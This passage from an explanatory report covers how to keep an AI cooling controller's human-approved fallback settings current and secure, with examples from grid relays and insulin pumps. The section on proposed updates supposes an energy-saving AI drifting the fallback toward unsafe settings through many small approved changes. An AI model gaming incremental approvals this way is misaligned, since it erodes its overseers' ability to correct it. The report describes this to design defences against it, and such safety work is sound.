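Engineers have several ways to keep the record current besides a fixed date.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | Slow changes, at the next review | Everything until then, or longer if nobody does the review |
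| Expiry | The same changes, and neglected reviews | Changes before the expiry date |
| Review triggered by a change | Sudden changes that somebody listed in advance | Unlisted changes, and small ones that add up |
| Continuous simulation of the fallback | Measured changes, within minutes | Broken equipment and errors in the simulation |

A record with only a review date stays in force if nobody does the review. If the record has an expiry date, the controller stops using it after that date, which makes the missed review visible but may remove a fallback that still worked. The controller should therefore warn people some weeks before the record expires.

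Triggers work well for changes that already involve paperwork, such as a new pump or a software update. FDA recommends that medical device manufacturers have a process for noticing when another company changes a component or drug their device uses, and for checking whether the device still meets its specifications. A cooling plant needs a similar process, because a supplier's update to a chiller could change how long the chiller takes to start.

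Continuous simulation repeatedly tests whether the fallback would work if it started now. In the cooling hall, this takes one line of arithmetic. Every few minutes, a program applies the record's formula to the current load and temperature and logs whether the controller could use version 8. Version 8 might be usable for 99 percent of readings in September but only 70 percent by November, which is a clear reason for a review long before an emergency. Like the conditions in the record, the program must not rely on the AI's decision model.

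The simulation would miss a change in how fast the air warms, for example after somebody moves the racks. The program can check the rate whenever the AI switches a chiller on or off, by comparing the actual temperature change with the predicted one.

A power grid requires far more computation. PNNL found the usual commercial tools too slow for a full study during operation. Idaho National Laboratory's *High-performance Computing-based Dynamically Adaptive Protection Schemes for Electric Grid* describes a project that linked a real-time grid simulator to high-performance computers and adjusted the protection settings to the grid's current state. The adjusted settings were less conservative than static ones, and the laboratory suggests a general shift to dynamic settings. Such a shift would keep settings more current, but engineers would have to approve the program that produces them. They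 would still need a static fallback for when the simulator or its data link fails.

For insulin pumps, the method that Gasca Garcia and colleagues propose could become a periodic check of the programmed rates. It finds large glucose peaks, assumes that meals caused them, removes the four hours around each one and looks for rises and falls in the remaining data. On average, meals had caused about 74 percent of the peaks it attributed to them. The method wouldn't work unchanged on an automated pump, because the pump's algorithm keeps glucose steady by varying the insulin. The check would have to compare the insulin the pump delivered between meals with the amount the programmed rates would have supplied.

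The hall needs more than one method. Simulation can detect the growing load, triggers can detect the new chiller software, and the expiry date limits how long any other change can go unnoticed.

### May the controller propose updates?

The AI has the most recent data on the plant, so it is well placed to notice when an approved setting no longer fits. It can reasonably draft a new version and attach the evidence, but a person, or a program a person has approved for the purpose, should decide whether to accept it. If the AI could rewrite its own fallback, it could carry a mistake in its model into the setting meant to protect against that mistake.

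The fallback can drift a long way even if a person approves each update. Suppose the AI, which is designed to save energy, proposes raising the fallback's water temperature by 0.5 °C each month. The supervisor approves each change because it is small and the hall has run well since the last one. After eight months the water temperature has risen from 17 to 21 °C, the temperature the AI had chosen just before the original overload. The supervisor would probably have rejected a single proposal to raise it by 4 °C.

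The approvals fail because each one compares the new setting with the previous one. The relay standard avoids this problem by changing its fault-current baseline only when the owner completes a full coordination study, so small changes add up. If the fault current falls by 3 percent a year, it will be 17 percent below the baseline after six years, which is enough to require a study. If engineers instead reset the baseline at each yearly comparison, they would see a 3 percent change each time and never start a study, even though the current would fall by 26 percent over ten years.

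The hall could adopt the same rule. Each proposal would list the total change since the last full trial as well as the change since the last version, and a total of more than, say, 1 °C would require a new trial. Conditions should have a limit too, not just settings. In the opening example, a limit on the total load added by tenants since the trial would have ended the approval when the second tenant moved in.

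A fixed baseline is useful only if the fallback worked when the baseline was set. FERC proposed requiring a coordination study for every initial baseline, because without one a relay owner could measure changes from a starting point at which the relays were already badly coordinated. FERC dropped the proposal after NERC objected that it would be a heavy burden, that most owners had very likely done such studies already, and that poor coordination was not a widespread risk. NERC's argument is somewhat persuasive for thousands of existing relays, but much less so for a newly installed AI controller, because its owner can test the fallback before the AI first takes over.

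Grid security rules are moving away from requiring a recorded baseline. The present standard on configuration changes requires grid companies to keep a baseline and update it within 30 days of a change. Its successor, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, replaces this with a requirement to authorize any change that alters how a security control behaves and to verify that the change did no harm. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the new standard in March as part of a package of 11 revised standards. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) ranks its changes among the most significant in the package for operations. The package takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

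Neither version would be sufficient for an AI controller's fallback. If updates can wait 30 days, the record may describe equipment that no longer exists, and the controller could need the record on any of those days. The person making a change should update the record in the same step. The new version also accepts a record permitting a system to make automatic changes as evidence that those changes were authorized. That makes sense for routine software patches, but a similar blanket permission for the AI would let it approve its own fallback.

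### Altered settings and forced returns

The record is an attractive target because it controls what the plant does when the AI is out of action. An attacker's change may have no visible effect for months. The hall should therefore give write access to as few people as possible and require two of them for each change, one to approve it and another to install it. The equipment should also check a digital signature, which shows who approved the record and that nobody has altered it since.

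Prevention can fail, so the owner also has to check for unauthorized changes. The new grid security standard requires this at least every 35 days on the most important systems, so an attacker who acts just after one check could go undetected for five weeks. The required checks cover security controls such as passwords, software and network access, but not settings such as a relay's trip current.

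In *Enhanced Adaptive Overcurrent Protection Scheme for AC Microgrid and Its Real-Time Validation*, Jagan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) propose checking relay settings continuously. Their test system is a small grid that can run connected to the main grid or alone, with its lines in a loop or in branches. Each of the four combinations has its own setting group, and an automation controller monitors whether the relays are configured correctly. Jagan and colleagues point out that ordinary schemes treat every command to change groups as genuine. A false command could make relays trip when nothing is wrong, or fail to trip during a fault.

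A signature check alone would not reveal this attack, because every stored group is authentic and the attacker has only selected the wrong one. The monitor has to compare the active group with the positions of the grid's switches, and it should get those positions by a route that the attacker can't use to send commands.

An attacker can also misuse the fallback without changing any file. The relays in the experiment by Mederer and colleagues return to conventional settings when the heartbeat stops for 120 ms, so anyone who can block the network that long can choose when they revert. If those settings no longer detect every fault, forcing the relays to revert disables part of the grid's protection. The owner can defend against this by keeping the fallback good enough to accept at any moment, even one that an attacker picks. Ignoring repeated triggers instead would be dangerous, since some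 may be real.

A related attack replays an old record. Suppose an attacker has a copy of version 7, the February settings that version 8 replaced. Its signature is valid because the supervisor signed it. Software engineers usually prevent this kind of rollback by having the device store the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower.

That defense conflicts with the purpose of a fallback, which is often to return to something older. If version 9 proves faulty, the hall has to return to version 8, but the device would reject it. The supervisor can reapprove the old settings as version 10. Reapproval takes time, so the device can also keep a short list of acceptable older versions and remove a version when somebody finds a weakness in it. A device that is offline then won't receive the new list, and should request it before accepting any record.

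### Drills and deliberate faults

A fallback that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump has a 5 percent chance per year of developing a hidden fault. If engineers test it every T years and repair what they find, the probability that it is broken at a random moment is roughly

0.05 × T/2

This is about 15 percent with a test every six years and about 0.2 percent with a monthly test. The calculation assumes that tests find every fault and cause none, but it shows why the grid's test intervals would be far too long for equipment that is easy to test.

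Normal operation can provide some of the tests. Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, for example, alternated daily between AI control and the old rules, which would quickly have exposed a failure in the old rules. The standard for remedial action schemes lets owners count a correct operation during a real event as a test. But a real event may use only part of the fallback, and the rest still needs testing.

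For version 8 of the cooling record, the engineers could run a drill for each branch:

1. On a mild morning, they block the AI's commands and check that the third pump and chiller start on time.
2. They repeat the drill but suppress the third chiller's confirmation. The fourth pump and chiller should start after one minute.
3. They feed the controller a false load of 9 megawatts. It should reject the record and start all four chillers.
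4. They disconnect the load meter. All four chillers should start, and the operations manager's phone should ring.

The last three drills use *fault injection*, in which engineers create a fault on purpose. Engineers should start these drills at a low load, so the hall has time to recover if something goes wrong, and have someone ready to stop them. They should also cut the real connection at least once, because a simulated failure may leave a hidden dependency in place. For example, a fallback that depends on the AI's server would pass every drill in which that server was still running.

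Users need testing too. FDA recommends that manufacturers verify that users can respond to a fallback mode, "perform the expected tasks", and understand how the device enters and leaves each mode. It warns of *skill degradation*, the loss of ability that can occur when automation consistently makes the decisions. In clinical studies, FDA recommends recording what users do when faults occur, because some mistakes appear only in realistic use.

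In the one-year study of children, insulin pumps left automatic mode 8.4 times a week at first and 4.2 times a week after three months. Fewer exits improve everyday life but also give families less practice with manual control. *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* reports interviews with adults whose pumps gave too much insulin after they became more active. Health staff advised them to use manual mode until the algorithm had adapted, which could be difficult for people used to automatic control. The programmed rates in manual mode may not have suited them either, because their activity had just changed.

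A user could practice by spending a quiet day in manual mode every few months, with their care team's agreement and a working glucose sensor. This would test the programmed rates and refresh the user's skills. An operator in the cooling hall could run the plant by hand for an hour. At least one drill should be unannounced and at night, because an operator waiting at the desk for an alarm will respond much faster than one at the other end of the building.

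FDA also recommends stress tests under the worst conditions a device could realistically meet, and a log of every switch into a fallback mode. The hall's log should record the load, the temperature and how long each step took, so engineers can compare the times with those in the record. If the third chiller took six minutes to start instead of four, the record's temperature formula is wrong, and the approval should be suspended until someone corrects the formula. The evidence field should list each successful drill with its conditions, because a drill at 5 megawatts shows that the chillers start but not that they can cool the hall at 8.5.
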